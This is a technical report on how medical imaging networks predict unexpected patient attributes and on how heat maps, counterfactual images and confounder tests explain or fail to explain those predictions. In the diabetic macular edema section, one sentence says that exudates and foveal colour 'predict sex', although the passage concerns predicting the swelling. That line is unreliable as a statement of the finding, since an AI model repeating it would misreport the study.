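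The study also shows why a hidden confounder can mislead a doctor even when the model's score is useful. Suppose a doctor raises her estimate of the risk because the patient has had a fall. She then raises it again because the model's score is high, not knowing that the score partly reflects features common in patients who fall. Badgeley and colleagues simulated a doctor who treats the score and the patient's details as independent evidence. The simulated doctor's AUC was 0.84, compared with 0.86 for a model trained on the image and the details together. The loss is small, but a doctor can't correct for it without knowing what the model has already taken into account.

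### When a hidden attribute harms the intended task

A disease model that encodes age, sex or race is harmful only if its diagnoses depend on that attribute in a way that fails at another hospital or causes more errors for one group.

*The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild* (2023), the preprint of *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, examines such demographic shortcuts. Its chest X-ray data show how a shortcut can help at one hospital and not at another. In Boston, 42.6% of women's X-rays and 37.2% of men's had no abnormal finding, so a network that rated all women as slightly more likely to be healthy would make fewer mistakes. At Stanford the figures were 10.2% and 9.9%, so the same adjustment would barely reduce its mistakes.

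The researchers applied algorithms designed to remove demographic shortcuts. On new patients from the same source, these narrowed the gaps between groups with little loss of accuracy. However, models corrected to be fair on their original data were not consistently fair on new datasets, according to the summary of the published study in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues, 2026).

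In *Effect of Demographic Bias on Skin Lesion Classification*, Raumanns, Schouten and colleagues (2026) trained models on sets with chosen proportions of men and women and of different ages, then tested them on a balanced set. Gaps in performance between the sexes came mainly from the mix of patients in training, but models did better on younger patients whatever the mix. One remedy they tried was adversarial training, which penalises a network if the patient's sex or age can be predicted from its internal representation. It narrowed or removed the sex gap when the training set was balanced or mostly female, but did little when it was mostly male. The pattern of gaps also changed on two outside datasets.

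In their own study, Lotfinia and colleagues begin by asking whether a model ranks patients less accurately in some groups or merely applies the wrong threshold to them. Most diagnostic models produce a score, and the hospital treats scores above a threshold as positive. Suppose that in group A, healthy patients' scores average 0 and sick patients' scores average 1.5, each with a standard deviation of 1. In group B, every score is 0.4 higher. The AUC is 0.86 in both groups. With a threshold of 1.0, the model gives false alarms to 16% of healthy patients in group A and 27% in group B, and detects 69% of sick patients in A and 82% in B.

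The team tested 117 chest X-ray classifiers, one for each pairing of nine publicly available backbones with 13 findings. They compared White, Black, Asian and Hispanic patients using a single threshold for each classifier (Stanford had no separate Hispanic group).

| Patients compared | Classifiers with a significant race difference in AUC | Classifiers with a significant race difference in false alarms | Median gap in false alarms per 100 X-rays without the finding |
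|---|---|---|---|
| Both hospitals together | 40 | 117 | 21 |
| Boston | 0 | 107 | 12 |
| Stanford | 0 | 54 | 6 |

Classifiers usually missed more disease in the groups where they gave fewer false alarms. Among Boston patients under 40, the typical classifier gave false alarms on 13% of X-rays without the finding from Hispanic patients and 28% of those from White patients. When the finding was present, it detected it in 50% of X-rays from Hispanic patients and 70% of those from White patients. The authors recommend that hospitals examine the threshold for each group before anyone retrains the model.

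The zeros for AUC do not show that the racial groups' AUCs are equal, as Lotfinia and colleagues acknowledge. In Boston, the median gap in AUC between the highest and lowest groups was 0.060, about the same as the 0.059 for both hospitals together. It was no longer significant partly because the groups were smaller, which raised the gap expected by chance from 0.035 to 0.046. A typical Boston classifier would have needed a gap of about 0.08 to count as significant. The Stanford result is stronger evidence of equality, since the median gap there was 0.034 and chance alone would give 0.033.

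The two studies conflict less than they seem to. If a network uses race as a shortcut by adding the same amount to every score in one group, the ranking within that group stays the same, but the numbers of false alarms and missed cases in that group change. A demographic shortcut can therefore produce the pattern that Lotfinia's team found, but so can real differences in how ill the patients are. When the team compared patients of similar age, with the same X-ray view, at the same hospital, the race differences in false alarms remained significant in 88 of the 117 classifiers, so age and view don't explain all of the differences.

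The choice of backbone also made little difference. The gap in false alarms was 9.3 per 100 with a random-weight backbone, 9.2 with the trained ones, and 9.6 after training on equal numbers from each racial group. This suggests that the gap doesn't come from anything the backbones learned about race. But the classifier on top could still have used race, which Glocker's team partly recovered even from a random backbone.

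The two teams disagree mainly about the remedy. The earlier team tried to remove the shortcut from the model, while Lotfinia's team would first look at the threshold. Changing a threshold is much less work than retraining, but Lotfinia's team didn't test it. Separate thresholds by race would also require the hospital to record each patient's race and act on it, which many patients and doctors would object to. The thresholds would probably also need resetting at each site, because Hispanic patients had the fewest false alarms in most of the Boston classifiers, while Black patients had the fewest in most of the Stanford ones.

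A network that seems to detect a patient's type of insurance may only be detecting age. In the two hospitals' data, patients aged 60 or older accounted for 81% of the X-rays of people on Medicare, the American public insurance that mainly covers older people, and 32% of the X-rays of people with private insurance. A network that could only tell whether a patient was at least 60 would separate these two groups with an AUC of about 0.75, without detecting anything about income. It could not separate private insurance from Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes, in the same way, because the share for Medicaid was 28%. Lotfinia's team compared patients within the same hospital and found that false alarms differed by insurance in 116 of the 117 classifiers. That number fell to 18 when they also compared patients within the same age band.

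### Which tests to demand

Researchers who find an unexpected prediction should report how well age and sex alone predict the attribute, and how much the image adds to them. The amount the image adds matters more, because an image can predict the attribute less accurately than age and sex do and still contribute new information. The baseline model, which doesn't use the image, should allow the relationship with age to be nonlinear and to differ between men and women. For attributes connected with care, it should also include the scanner, department and hospital. It can't include unrecorded factors, such as the reversed colours at Mount Sinai.

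The report should then give the model's accuracy among patients who are alike in the suspected confounders. Matching on many variables leaves few patients, so a failure to find an effect may mean only that the groups were too small. Matching can also remove a real difference that the model relies on. If a network predicts sex from eye size, for example, its predictions will fail among men and women with eyes of equal size, even though eye size does differ between the sexes.

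Finally, the model needs external validation, with separate results for each hospital, because pooling hospitals can produce misleadingly good results, as Zech's team found. A different camera at a new hospital could hide a real signal, so a drop in accuracy there doesn't prove that the original signal was an artefact. Good accuracy at the new hospital still leaves open the possibility of confounders that exist everywhere. Zech and colleagues give the example of a collapsed lung, which doctors treat with a chest drain. A network that detects the drain will seem to recognise collapsed lungs at any hospital that uses drains, but it may miss untreated patients.

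Some shortcuts may escape all of these tests. *Mask of Truth* covered parts of medical images and measured the change in AUC, finding strong signs of shortcuts in chest X-rays but none in glaucoma detection. The paper warns that a confounder can lie in the part of the eye a doctor would examine, and covering the rest of the image won't expose it.

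## Heat maps: what they show and where they fail

A heat map, also called a saliency map, is a coloured overlay that marks the parts of an image that a given method scores as important to the model's output. Making one requires only a trained network and one image, whereas a cropping or filtering experiment usually requires training a new network. Methods define importance differently, so two correctly computed maps of the same photograph can look different.

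### How software computes the maps

The simplest map shows how sensitive the output is to each pixel. If S is the network's score for an attribute and xᵢ is the brightness of pixel i, the importance of that pixel is the gradient

Eᵢ = ∂S/∂xᵢ

This is the rate at which S changes when pixel i alone gets very slightly brighter. Training computes such rates for the network's weights, and the same calculation gives them for all the pixels at once.

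A gradient can miss a feature that strongly affects the score. Suppose the score rises with the brightness of one spot until the brightness reaches 1, then stays constant. If the spot's brightness is 2, changing it slightly doesn't change the score. The gradient is therefore zero and the spot is blank on the map, even though it is the only reason for the score.

Integrated gradients deal with this by comparing the photograph, x, with a baseline image, b, which is usually black. The computer fades from the baseline to the photograph in small steps, averages the gradient over the steps, and multiplies the average by the total change in the pixel:

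IGᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂S/∂xᵢ(b + α(x − b)) dα

Here α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the photograph. For the bright spot, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the fade and 0 over the second. The average gradient of 0.5 times the change of 2 gives 1, which is the whole score. In general, the values for all the pixels add up to the difference between the photograph's score and the baseline's. But the values depend on the baseline. If the baseline is black, any black pixel in the photograph gets a value of zero, even if the network relies on that pixel being black.

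Grad-CAM, a very common method in medical imaging, works on a late layer of the network instead of the pixels. A convolutional layer slides many small pattern detectors over the picture, and each detector k produces a coarse grid, Aᵏ, of how strongly it responds at each position. Grad-CAM gives each grid a weight equal to its average gradient over the Z cells, adds up the weighted grids, and sets negative totals to zero:

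αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂S/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ

Map = max(0, Σₖ αₖAᵏ)

Suppose a model has two detectors, each producing a 2 × 2 grid of responses. The first responds with 4 in the top right cell and 0 elsewhere, and has a weight of 0.5. The second responds with 2 everywhere and has a weight of −0.25. The weighted total is 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 in the top right cell and −0.5 in the others. Negative totals are set to zero, so the map marks only the top right and hides any area that counted against the attribute. Software then stretches the grid over the picture. If a 14 × 14 grid covers an X-ray 2,000 pixels wide, each cell is about 143 pixels across, so the map can't show whether a thin vessel or the tissue beside it mattered.

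Learned attention is part of the network itself. The network divides the image into regions and computes for each region a list of numbers, hᵢ, and a relevance score, eᵢ. It turns the scores into weights that add up to 1,

aᵢ = exp(eᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(eⱼ)

and makes its prediction from the weighted sum Σᵢ aᵢhᵢ. The map shows the weights. Four regions with scores of 2, 0, 0 and 0 get weights of 0.71, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.10. Because the weights must add up to 1, the network has to put them somewhere, even in a photograph that contains nothing useful. A large weight doesn't guarantee a large effect either. If the final layer multiplies the sum by weights w, region i contributes aᵢ(w · hᵢ) to the output, which can be zero however large aᵢ is.

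### What ophthalmologists saw in the retinal maps

Poplin and colleagues used learned attention to examine their models' predictions from retinal photographs. They made 100 maps for each factor, shuffled them, and asked three ophthalmologists to tick the features each map highlighted. The ophthalmologists could tick more than one feature and didn't know which factor each map was for. The last column gives the main networks' accuracy, measured on UK Biobank data for every factor except HbA1c.

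| Factor | Vessels | Optic disc | Non-specific | Main networks' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 95% | 33% | 38% | R² 0.74 |
| Sex | 71% | 78% | 50% | AUC 0.97 |
| Smoking | 91% | 25% | 38% | AUC 0.71 |
| HbA1c | 78% | 32% | 46% | R² 0.09 |
| Systolic blood pressure | 98% | 14% | 54% | R² 0.36 |
| Diastolic blood pressure | 29% | 5% | 97% | R² 0.32 |
| BMI | 1% | 6% | 99% | R² 0.13 |

The optic disc result for sex is probably the most informative. Vessels run across most of the retina, so a randomly placed patch would often touch one, but it would touch the disc less often because the disc is small. The maps highlighted the disc more than twice as often for sex as for any other factor. The doctors didn't know which maps were for sex, so their expectations can't explain the difference.

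However, the maps and the predictions came from different networks. The main results are averages over ten large networks, each trained to predict several factors together. For the maps, the team trained a smaller network for each factor. They describe these networks as less powerful and give no accuracy figures for them. A small network trained to predict only sex might rely on the optic disc while the large ones rely on something else, so the abstract's claim that "our models used distinct aspects of the anatomy" is too strong.

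The two blood pressure rows are also hard to reconcile. The main networks predicted systolic and diastolic pressure about equally well, yet the maps highlighted vessels in 98% of cases for systolic and 29% for diastolic. The small networks may have used quite different image features to predict these similar quantities, or the maps may be unstable. Training each small network several times from different random weights would help distinguish these explanations, but the paper doesn't report doing this.

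Vessels are highlighted in 78% of the HbA1c maps, although the main network could barely predict HbA1c. A map can therefore highlight plausible anatomy even when the network barely predicts the outcome.

Poplin's team was encouraged that the maps for several heart-risk factors marked blood vessels, and took this as one sign that the predictions would hold elsewhere. But the maps for age and systolic pressure both mark vessels, as they also would if the blood pressure network were mostly estimating age. To show that vessels were necessary for either prediction, the team would have had to cover them and measure the loss of accuracy.

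### Maps of networks that have learned nothing

A map that explains a network's prediction should change if the network's learned weights are replaced with random ones. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, using a network trained to recognise objects in everyday photographs. They randomised the weights layer by layer, working back from the output, and redrew the maps at each stage.

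The plain gradient and Grad-CAM maps differed between the trained network and the random one. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back to the pixels, gave almost the same map for both. So did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies Guided Backpropagation's map by Grad-CAM's.

In the integrated gradients map, the outline of a bird remained visible after several layers had been randomized, but the signs, which show whether each pixel raised or lowered the score, no longer matched the original. The outline survives because the method multiplies the gradient by each pixel's difference from the baseline, so the image shows through even when the gradients are noise. Someone judging the map by eye could easily think it still explained the prediction. A follow-up, *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021), found that every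 tested method that leaves the gradients unmodified was sensitive to random weights.

In a second test, Adebayo's team shuffled the training labels. The networks memorised the shuffled labels, reaching over 95% accuracy on the training images, but did no better than chance on new ones. Guided Backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten digit as relevant, although the network had learned no connection between the digit's shape and its label.

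Some of the maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp changes in brightness without a trained model. Adebayo and colleagues show why this can happen in a very small network. The gradient at a pixel depends on the pattern of active units nearby, which stays the same across a uniform area and changes at an edge. Edges therefore stand out whatever task the network is meant to perform.

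This matters for the retina, where the vessels and the rim of the optic disc form many of the sharpest edges. A map that only traced edges would therefore appear to highlight the anatomy that doctors care about. Poplin's maps show more than edges, because they differed greatly between factors, and an edge detector would have produced the same map for all of them.

Results have been less reassuring on medical images than on everyday photographs. In *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, Arun and colleagues (2020) tested eight methods on two chest X-ray datasets, one for collapsed lungs and one for pneumonia. When the model's weights were randomized, five methods failed the test on the collapsed-lung dataset and two failed on the pneumonia dataset. At least three methods therefore failed on the first but passed on the second, so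 passing on one dataset doesn't show that a method is reliable on another.

### Tests against known lesions

When doctors know where a disease is, researchers can check whether the heat map marks the same place. All eight methods that Arun and colleagues tested did worse than networks trained to locate the abnormality. A later comparison on chest X-rays used seven methods and several network designs. *In-Depth Evaluation of Saliency Maps for Interpreting Convolutional Neural Network Decisions* (Sigut, Fumero and colleagues, 2023) reports that Grad-CAM did best in that comparison, but that all seven methods differed significantly from what human experts marked. Pranav Rajpurkar, one of the researchers who ran the comparison, concluded that the maps are "not yet reliable enough to validate individual clinical decisions" (quoted in Harvard Catalyst's *Approach to demystify black box AI not ready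 for prime time*).

*Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images* (Müller-Franzes, Khader and colleagues, 2025) tested maps on scans made up of many slices, comparing Grad-CAM on a standard convolutional network with the attention maps of a transformer, a network design built around learned attention. A radiologist with five years' experience judged 50 maps from each method for each kind of scan, without knowing which method had produced each map. He recorded whether the map highlighted a slice containing the lesion and whether it pointed to the lesion's core.

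| Scan and lesion | Network and map | AUC | Right slice | Core of lesion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast MRI, cancer | Convolutional, Grad-CAM | 0.91 | 23 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| Breast MRI, cancer | Transformer, attention | 0.94 | 40 of 50 | 26 of 50 |
| Chest CT, lung nodule | Convolutional, Grad-CAM | 0.92 | 14 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| Chest CT, lung nodule | Transformer, attention | 0.95 | 49 of 50 | 28 of 50 |
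| Knee MRI, torn meniscus | Convolutional, Grad-CAM | 0.69 | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| Knee MRI, torn meniscus | Transformer, attention | 0.85 | 47 of 50 | 3 of 50 |

None of the 150 Grad-CAM maps pointed to the core of a lesion, even though the convolutional network was fairly accurate on the breast and chest scans. The attention maps did much better, but still missed the core in 93 of 150 cases. Because the two kinds of map came from different networks, the study can't show how much of the improvement came from the mapping method. It also relied on one radiologist's judgement, a limitation the team acknowledge.

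Some developers report much better results for their own networks. Clinicians reviewed 100 Grad-CAM maps for *PulmoX-Net*, a chest X-ray classifier from 2026, and found a full or partial match with the expected abnormality in 95%. They also found that 9% of the maps highlighted visible artefacts. The review covered only X-rays that the network had classified correctly, so it did not test whether a map would warn a doctor of a mistake. In 92.7% of 300 X-rays, the Grad-CAM map for *HybridCATNet*, a pneumonia detector from the same year, covered more than 70% of the area that radiologists had annotated.

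When a heat map doesn't match the doctor's marks, the map may misrepresent the network, or it may correctly show that the network relies on something else. For example, Sigut and colleagues trained 20 networks of four designs to recognise glaucoma and applied nine mapping methods to each. Glaucoma damages the optic nerve and enlarges the cup, a hollow in the middle of the optic disc, so ophthalmologists compare the cup's diameter with the disc's. The mapping methods often disagreed with one another. The areas they most often marked as most relevant were the background and the sides of the disc nearest the nose and the temple, which didn't generally match the standard medical criteria.

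The networks might have used those areas, but when nine methods disagree about the same network, a doctor can't tell which map to believe. *Explainable Deep Learning for COVID-19 and Pneumonia Classification in Chest X-ray Images*, a 2026 paper, shows the problem with 15 maps of a single X-ray from a patient with pneumonia, all made by variants of one family of methods. Several mark the cloudy area in the lower lung, while others mark normal anatomy and the background.

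Maps can also change when the method stays the same. In *Balancing misclassification errors in image-based inference using problem domain semantics*, the overlap between maps and experts' marks varied substantially across five training runs that differed only in their random starting weights. The maps may accurately show that the five networks relied on different parts of the images, but a map from one run would still be a poor guide to what the disease looks like.

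Tests that don't need a doctor's marks can be hard to interpret. Brima and Atemkeng (2024), in *Saliency-driven explainable deep learning in medical imaging*, started with a completely blurred image and restored the pixels that the map ranked highest, to see how soon the network's prediction recovered. On one version of this measure, random maps sometimes scored higher than established methods. The result alone doesn't show whether those methods failed or the measure was poor.

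### Why unexpected predictions are the hardest case

When a model predicts sex from the retina, no one can check whether its heat map highlights the right area, since no one knows whether such an area exists. Arun's team recommend training a network to locate the abnormality directly, but that wouldn't work here because the network would have to learn from experts' outlines, and experts don't know what to outline.

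If many weak features produce the prediction, as the theory section showed they can, even a perfectly accurate heat map may be useless. Suppose the score is the sum of 100 measurements from different places in the retina, each with a weight of 1. Adebayo and colleagues point out that the gradient of a weighted sum is its weights, so the gradient map would accurately show the same value, 1, in all 100 places.

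Integrated gradients would produce a more colourful map, but not a more helpful one. If the baseline is the average woman, and men average 0.2 higher on each measurement with a standard deviation of 1, then a typical man's 100 contributions add up to 20, but about 42 of them are negative and the largest is about 2.7. The brightest spot on his map is the measurement on which he happens to be most unusual. Another man's brightest spot would be somewhere else, and a doctor comparing the two maps would find no consistent sign.

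A flat map might result from a signal that is spread out in this way, from a network that relies on a property of the whole picture, such as sharpness, or from a failure of the heat-map method. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* found that differences in sharpness and contrast distinguished positive from negative cases in a public collection of COVID-19 X-rays. The non-specific maps for BMI are compatible with all three explanations.

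Even when a heat map marks one small area, it doesn't show which property of that area matters. If the optic disc is important for predicting sex, the reason could be its size, shape, colour or position in the frame, or the vessels that pass through it. That last explanation would fit the 71% of maps for sex that also highlighted vessels. A model may also be able to make the same prediction without the marked area. In the X-ray experiments, networks could still predict race after researchers covered the areas their heat maps marked.

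### The viewer supplies the missing meaning

A heat map shows which part of an image influenced a prediction, but the viewer has to decide what the network responded to there. A doctor is less likely to notice this gap when the diagnosis is ordinary than when it is unexpected. If the map marks a cloudy patch of lung, she will readily assume that the network recognised pneumonia, because that is what she sees in the patch. But the map would look the same if the network had responded to the edge of a rib or the contrast of the image at that spot. In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argue that current explanation methods are unlikely to help with decisions about individual patients.

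A heat map can make a doctor more confident without giving her better grounds for it. Babic and colleagues, quoted in HealthExec's *Explainable AI’s pros ‘not what they appear’*, call this "ersatz understanding".

Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, reply that this objection applies mainly to certain kinds of data. In a hospital record, each input has its own meaning. If an explanation highlights a patient's glucose and BMI, a doctor can judge whether those are sensible reasons for the prediction. They add that people's misuse of explanations is a reason to train them better, and no more a reason to abandon explanations than scientists' frequent misuse of p-values is a reason to abandon significance tests. Doctors who check individual explanations might also notice a fault that affects many patients.

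But Cinà and colleagues concede the point for images. A single pixel has no meaning of its own, and when a map marks the shape of a kidney, we don't know whether the network recognised a kidney or something else in the same place. This applies to all the predictions in this report from retinas, X-rays and tissue slides. When a prediction is unexpected, the doctor doesn't even have an established sign to read into the map, so she may be tempted to invent a reason for whatever it marks.

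The two sides agree more about using explanations to check models than about using them to advise doctors. *Trust and accuracy*, the Schwartz Reisman Institute's report of a talk by Ghassemi, says that explanations can and should be used to audit systems for flaws and biases. Cinà's team likewise suggest that developers use explanations to discard implausible models before a clinical trial.

### How heat maps exposed shortcuts in COVID-19 models

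Early in the pandemic, several teams reported networks that could detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays very accurately. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks in the same way to find out what such networks learn. The 408 positive X-rays in the training data came from figures in scientific papers and other online sources, while the 112,120 negative ones came from a single American hospital. A network could therefore use any consistent difference between the two sources as a shortcut to predict the label.

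The networks lost half of their predictive performance when the team tested them on X-rays from a hospital system in Spain. The team then drew maps with a version of integrated gradients that averages over many baselines, here X-rays of patients without COVID-19, instead of using a single black image. Some maps marked the lungs, while others marked the bottom corners of the image, the diaphragm, added arrows, or the letters that technicians place on an X-ray to show left and right.

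DeGrave and colleagues tested the maps by swapping the letters between a positive and a negative X-ray and measuring the change in the network's output. In the pair shown in the paper, the predicted odds of COVID-19 fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive image and rose by a factor of about a million for the negative one. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None of these lowered the positive image's odds as much, and only four raised the negative image's odds more.

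The position of the shoulders was a less obvious clue. They tended to be at the top edge of positive X-rays and slightly lower in negative ones. When the team moved the shoulders of a negative X-ray to the top corners, the predicted odds rose by a factor of about 700. Again, only four of 1,000 random patches had a larger effect.

The maps were useful here because they marked places that couldn't contain evidence of the disease. Anyone can see that a network shouldn't diagnose COVID-19 from a letter in the corner, even without knowing what the disease looks like. A mark on the lungs would have been much weaker evidence that the network was working properly, because the network could have been responding to almost anything there. In *The emerging role of artificial intelligence enabled electrocardiograms in healthcare* (2023), Sau and Ng similarly describe heat maps for heart recordings as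 better suited to catching a model focusing on the wrong thing than to truly explaining the model.

The maps also didn't have to be right every time. The team used them to choose which part of the image to alter, then tested that choice with the swap, so a misleading map would only have led to a failed experiment. A doctor who relies on a map to judge one patient's result has no such test.

The same approach could be tried on retinal photographs. Some of the maps for BMI and diastolic blood pressure highlighted the photograph's circular border, which contains no anatomy. Poplin and colleagues suggested that the signal was spread throughout the image, but the border might also reflect how staff positioned the patient or the camera. Researchers could test this by covering the border with an identical frame in every photograph and retraining the networks. A fall in accuracy would mean the border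 had been helping the prediction, and otherwise they could rule out that explanation.

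## Generated images and measured features: sex in the retina

A counterfactual image is a generated version of a photograph, altered so that the classifier changes its prediction. A doctor can compare it with the original and look for the difference. This can suggest what about an area matters to the classifier, whereas a heat map shows only which area matters.

Ilanchezian, Boreiko and colleagues (2023), in *Generating Realistic Counterfactuals for Retinal Fundus and OCT Images using Diffusion Models*, require the changes to be minimal and realistic, and to leave the classifier confident of its new answer. One way to write this goal, for a photograph x and a target answer t, is to look for the image x′ that minimises

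L(x′) = −log p(t | x′) + λ · d(x, x′)

among images that could pass for real photographs. Here p(t | x′) is the probability that the classifier gives to the target answer, d measures how different the two images are, and λ sets how much closeness counts. The first term falls to zero as the classifier becomes certain.

Without a requirement that the image be realistic, the search usually produces a useless one. Changes too faint for anyone to see can flip a network's answer, and such an image scores very well on both terms even though a doctor can't see what changed. The methods below differ mainly in how they keep the image realistic and how much they involve the classifier.

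### Translating one class into another

*Scientific Discovery by Generating Counterfactuals using Image Translation* (Narayanaswamy, Venugopalan and colleagues, 2020) used generated images to explain a prediction of diabetic macular edema, a swelling of the central retina. The best test for the swelling is an OCT scan, which shows the retina's thickness. Doctors who have only a fundus photograph look for hard exudates, yellow fatty deposits that often accompany the swelling. A network trained on doctors' readings of photographs had an AUC of 0.74. A network of the same design, trained on the same photographs but labeled with diagnoses from OCT scans, had an AUC of 0.85, so it had probably found a sign that the doctors didn't use.

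The team trained two translators, g to add the disease to a photograph and f to remove it. Each translator works against a discriminator, a network that learns to tell the translator's output from real photographs of the target class. This pushes the translators to produce realistic images. A further penalty applies when a round trip doesn't return the original image:

L_cycle = |f(g(x)) − x| + |g(f(y)) − y|

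where x is a healthy eye, y is a diseased one, and the computer averages over many photographs. The penalty discourages the translators from redrawing parts of the eye that have nothing to do with the disease. The method doesn't need photographs of the same eye with and without the disease.

The translation models were trained without using the classifier. The team then tested the translated photographs on the classifier, which had an AUC of 0.85 on untranslated ones. If the translation had swapped the two classes perfectly, the AUC would have dropped to 0.15, because the classifier would have ranked pairs wrongly as often as it had previously ranked them correctly. The AUC fell, and it kept falling as the team applied the translation up to four times.

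Repeating the translation also made the changes easier to see. Translator g added hard exudates and brightened the area around the fovea, the small pit at the centre of the retina that gives the sharpest vision. The brightening was too faint to see until after several rounds. The team suggest that a darker centre in the healthy versions makes the pit stand out more, which would make sense because swelling should make the pit shallower.

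They then turned what they saw into measurements, taking the average red, green and blue brightness within ten concentric circles around the fovea.

| Information given to the classifier | AUC |
|---|---|
| Presence of hard exudates | 0.74 |
| Colours around the fovea | 0.76 |
| Both | 0.82 |
| The photograph, cropped | 0.85 |

Two signs that a doctor can understand therefore predict sex almost as well as the network does. The scores may be slightly high because they come from images the team also used for tuning. A version of the network trained to predict other facts about the patient at the same time reached 0.89, which leaves more to explain. Still, few unexpected results in medical imaging have come this close to being fully explained.

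### Letting the classifier guide the generator

A translator trained without the classifier learns how the two classes differ in the data, which may not be how the classifier distinguishes them. In *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (2024), Lang and colleagues used the classifier to guide the training of an image generator. They then searched the generator's internal controls for those that most changed the classifier's output. Each control changes one attribute of the image, so an expert can watch that attribute vary while the rest stays roughly the same.

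Lang's team applied this method to eight prediction tasks on fundus photographs, photographs of the outside of the eye, and chest X-rays. They showed the attributes to a panel of experts from several disciplines, who proposed explanations. Some attributes were familiar signs, such as an enlarged heart. Others were confounders. For example, eye make-up was associated with a prediction of low haemoglobin, probably because women have lower haemoglobin on average and wear more make-up. The team also found previously unreported differences in the fundus associated with sex. They presented all of these as hypotheses, and the method doesn't establish causes.

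Ilanchezian's team instead used a diffusion model, which learns to make images by removing noise. During training, the computer adds random noise to photographs over 1,000 steps until no picture remains, and a network learns to reverse each step. To make a counterfactual image, the software adds noise to a photograph for only half of the steps, which preserves its larger structures, and then removes it. At each step of the removal, it also shifts the picture in the direction

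λc · u_class − λd · u_distance

The first arrow, u_class, points in the direction that most raises the classifier's probability for the target answer. The second, u_distance, points away from the original photograph, so subtracting it moves the picture back toward the original. Both arrows have length one, and the two λs set their strengths.

The team tested the method on diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes. When an ordinary classifier guided the generator, the changes made to add the disease to a healthy eye were hardly noticeable. A robust classifier worked much better. It is penalised during training for changing its answer when an image changes slightly, so it has to rely on features large enough to see. But it was less accurate, with a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on each class) of 74%, compared with 81% for the ordinary one.

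As a compromise, the team took the robust classifier's direction but kept it within 30 degrees of the ordinary classifier's. The generated lesions were almost as clear. However, the resulting image partly explains the robust classifier, which isn't the network a clinic would want to use.

Ten specialists, including two of the study's authors, then tried to pick out the generated image from a set of three. They were right 36% of the time for the diffusion images, compared with 33% expected from guessing. With an older method that adjusts the photograph without a diffusion model, ophthalmologists identified the generated image 90% of the time.

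The altered images depended heavily on λd, which controls how strongly they are kept close to the original. The table shows how often they failed to change the classifier's prediction.

| Original photograph | λd = 0.7 | λd = 0.5 | λd = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy eye, altered to look diseased | 4.1% | 1.4% | 0% |
| Diseased eye, altered to look healthy | 27.0% | 14.0% | 6.0% |

At a setting of 0.2, the software removed more of the lesions but also altered the blood vessels heavily and unnecessarily. The team chose 0.5, which they called "frankly a qualitative judgment". Doctors could make that judgement because they know what diabetic retinopathy looks like, but when the images were generated to show sex, nobody could tell whether changes to the vessels were a side effect or a real difference between the sexes.

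### Changes that the classifier ignores

A realistic counterfactual image can include changes that have no effect on the classifier, because features of real eyes occur together. For example, a classifier might score a retina as 2 × vessel width + disc contrast, in standard units, and ignore the background colour. It labels a retina "male" if the score is above a threshold, and one woman's photograph scores 1 below that threshold. The smallest change that raises her score by 1 increases vessel width by 0.4 and disc contrast by 0.2, since 2 × 0.4 + 0.2 = 1.

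Suppose that in real photographs the background colour always rises with vessel width by the same amount. A realistic image with wider vessels must then change in colour too, which moves it further from the original than widening the vessels alone would. The smallest realistic change is now 0.33 in each of the three features. A doctor would see three equal changes, although the classifier gives the vessels twice as much weight as the disc and gives the colour none.

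To find out which changes matter, researchers can make each one separately in the original photograph and record the change in the classifier's score S:

Δⱼ = S(x with only feature j changed) − S(x)

In the example, this gives 0.67 for the vessels, 0.33 for the disc and 0 for the colour. Researchers should also run the test in reverse, by undoing one change at a time in the generated image. If the classifier needed both wider vessels and a sharper disc to flip its answer, making either change alone in the original would not flip it, but undoing either one in the generated image would flip it back. The first test is still needed because, if either change were enough on its own, undoing just one would leave the answer flipped, and both would look irrelevant.

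A single change can make the image unrealistic again, and the classifier might respond to that. Control changes of the same size elsewhere in the image help to rule this out, as they did when DeGrave's team swapped the letters on COVID-19 X-rays. Even a clean result explains only the model's behaviour, not why men in the data have wider vessels.

Narayanaswamy's team didn't report this test for the two changes they found. They showed that exudates and the colour of the fovea are enough to make nearly the same predictions, so the network probably uses them. But a network could reach a similar AUC using other features.

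### Measuring the retina by hand

Of all the unexpected predictions, sex from retinal photographs is the one researchers have traced furthest from a model to a sign they can name. Yamashita, Asaoka and colleagues (2020), in *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans*, measured features of the eye instead of training an image network. They photographed the right eyes of 112 healthy Japanese volunteers (76 men and 36 women, average age 26) and took 39 measurements of each, including the angles of the main vessels, the shape of the optic disc, and the red, green and blue brightness at eight spots around the disc.

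A formula that combined seven of these measurements predicted sex with an AUC of 0.779. The team tested it by repeatedly fitting it to 111 of the 112 volunteers and predicting the sex of the one left out. In their abstract, they call the result a "discrimination accuracy rate" of 77.9%, and later papers have repeated it as an accuracy. The difference between AUC and accuracy matters here because guessing that everyone was a man would be right for 68% of these volunteers.

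Most of the predictive power seems to come from colour. Blue brightness on the side of the disc nearest the temple averaged 40.3 in men and 51.9 in women, with standard deviations of about 12. If both distributions are normal, the formula in the theory section gives an AUC of about 0.75 for that measurement alone.

Earlier studies of eye anatomy help Yamashita and colleagues explain why men's and women's retinas look different in photographs. Men have a thinner choroid, the layer of blood vessels behind the retina, so its large vessels show through more clearly and make the photograph redder. Women's eyes tend to be narrower for their length, which would bring the arteries on the temple side closer to the centre of the retina and tilt the optic disc, making it look more oval, differences the team also found.

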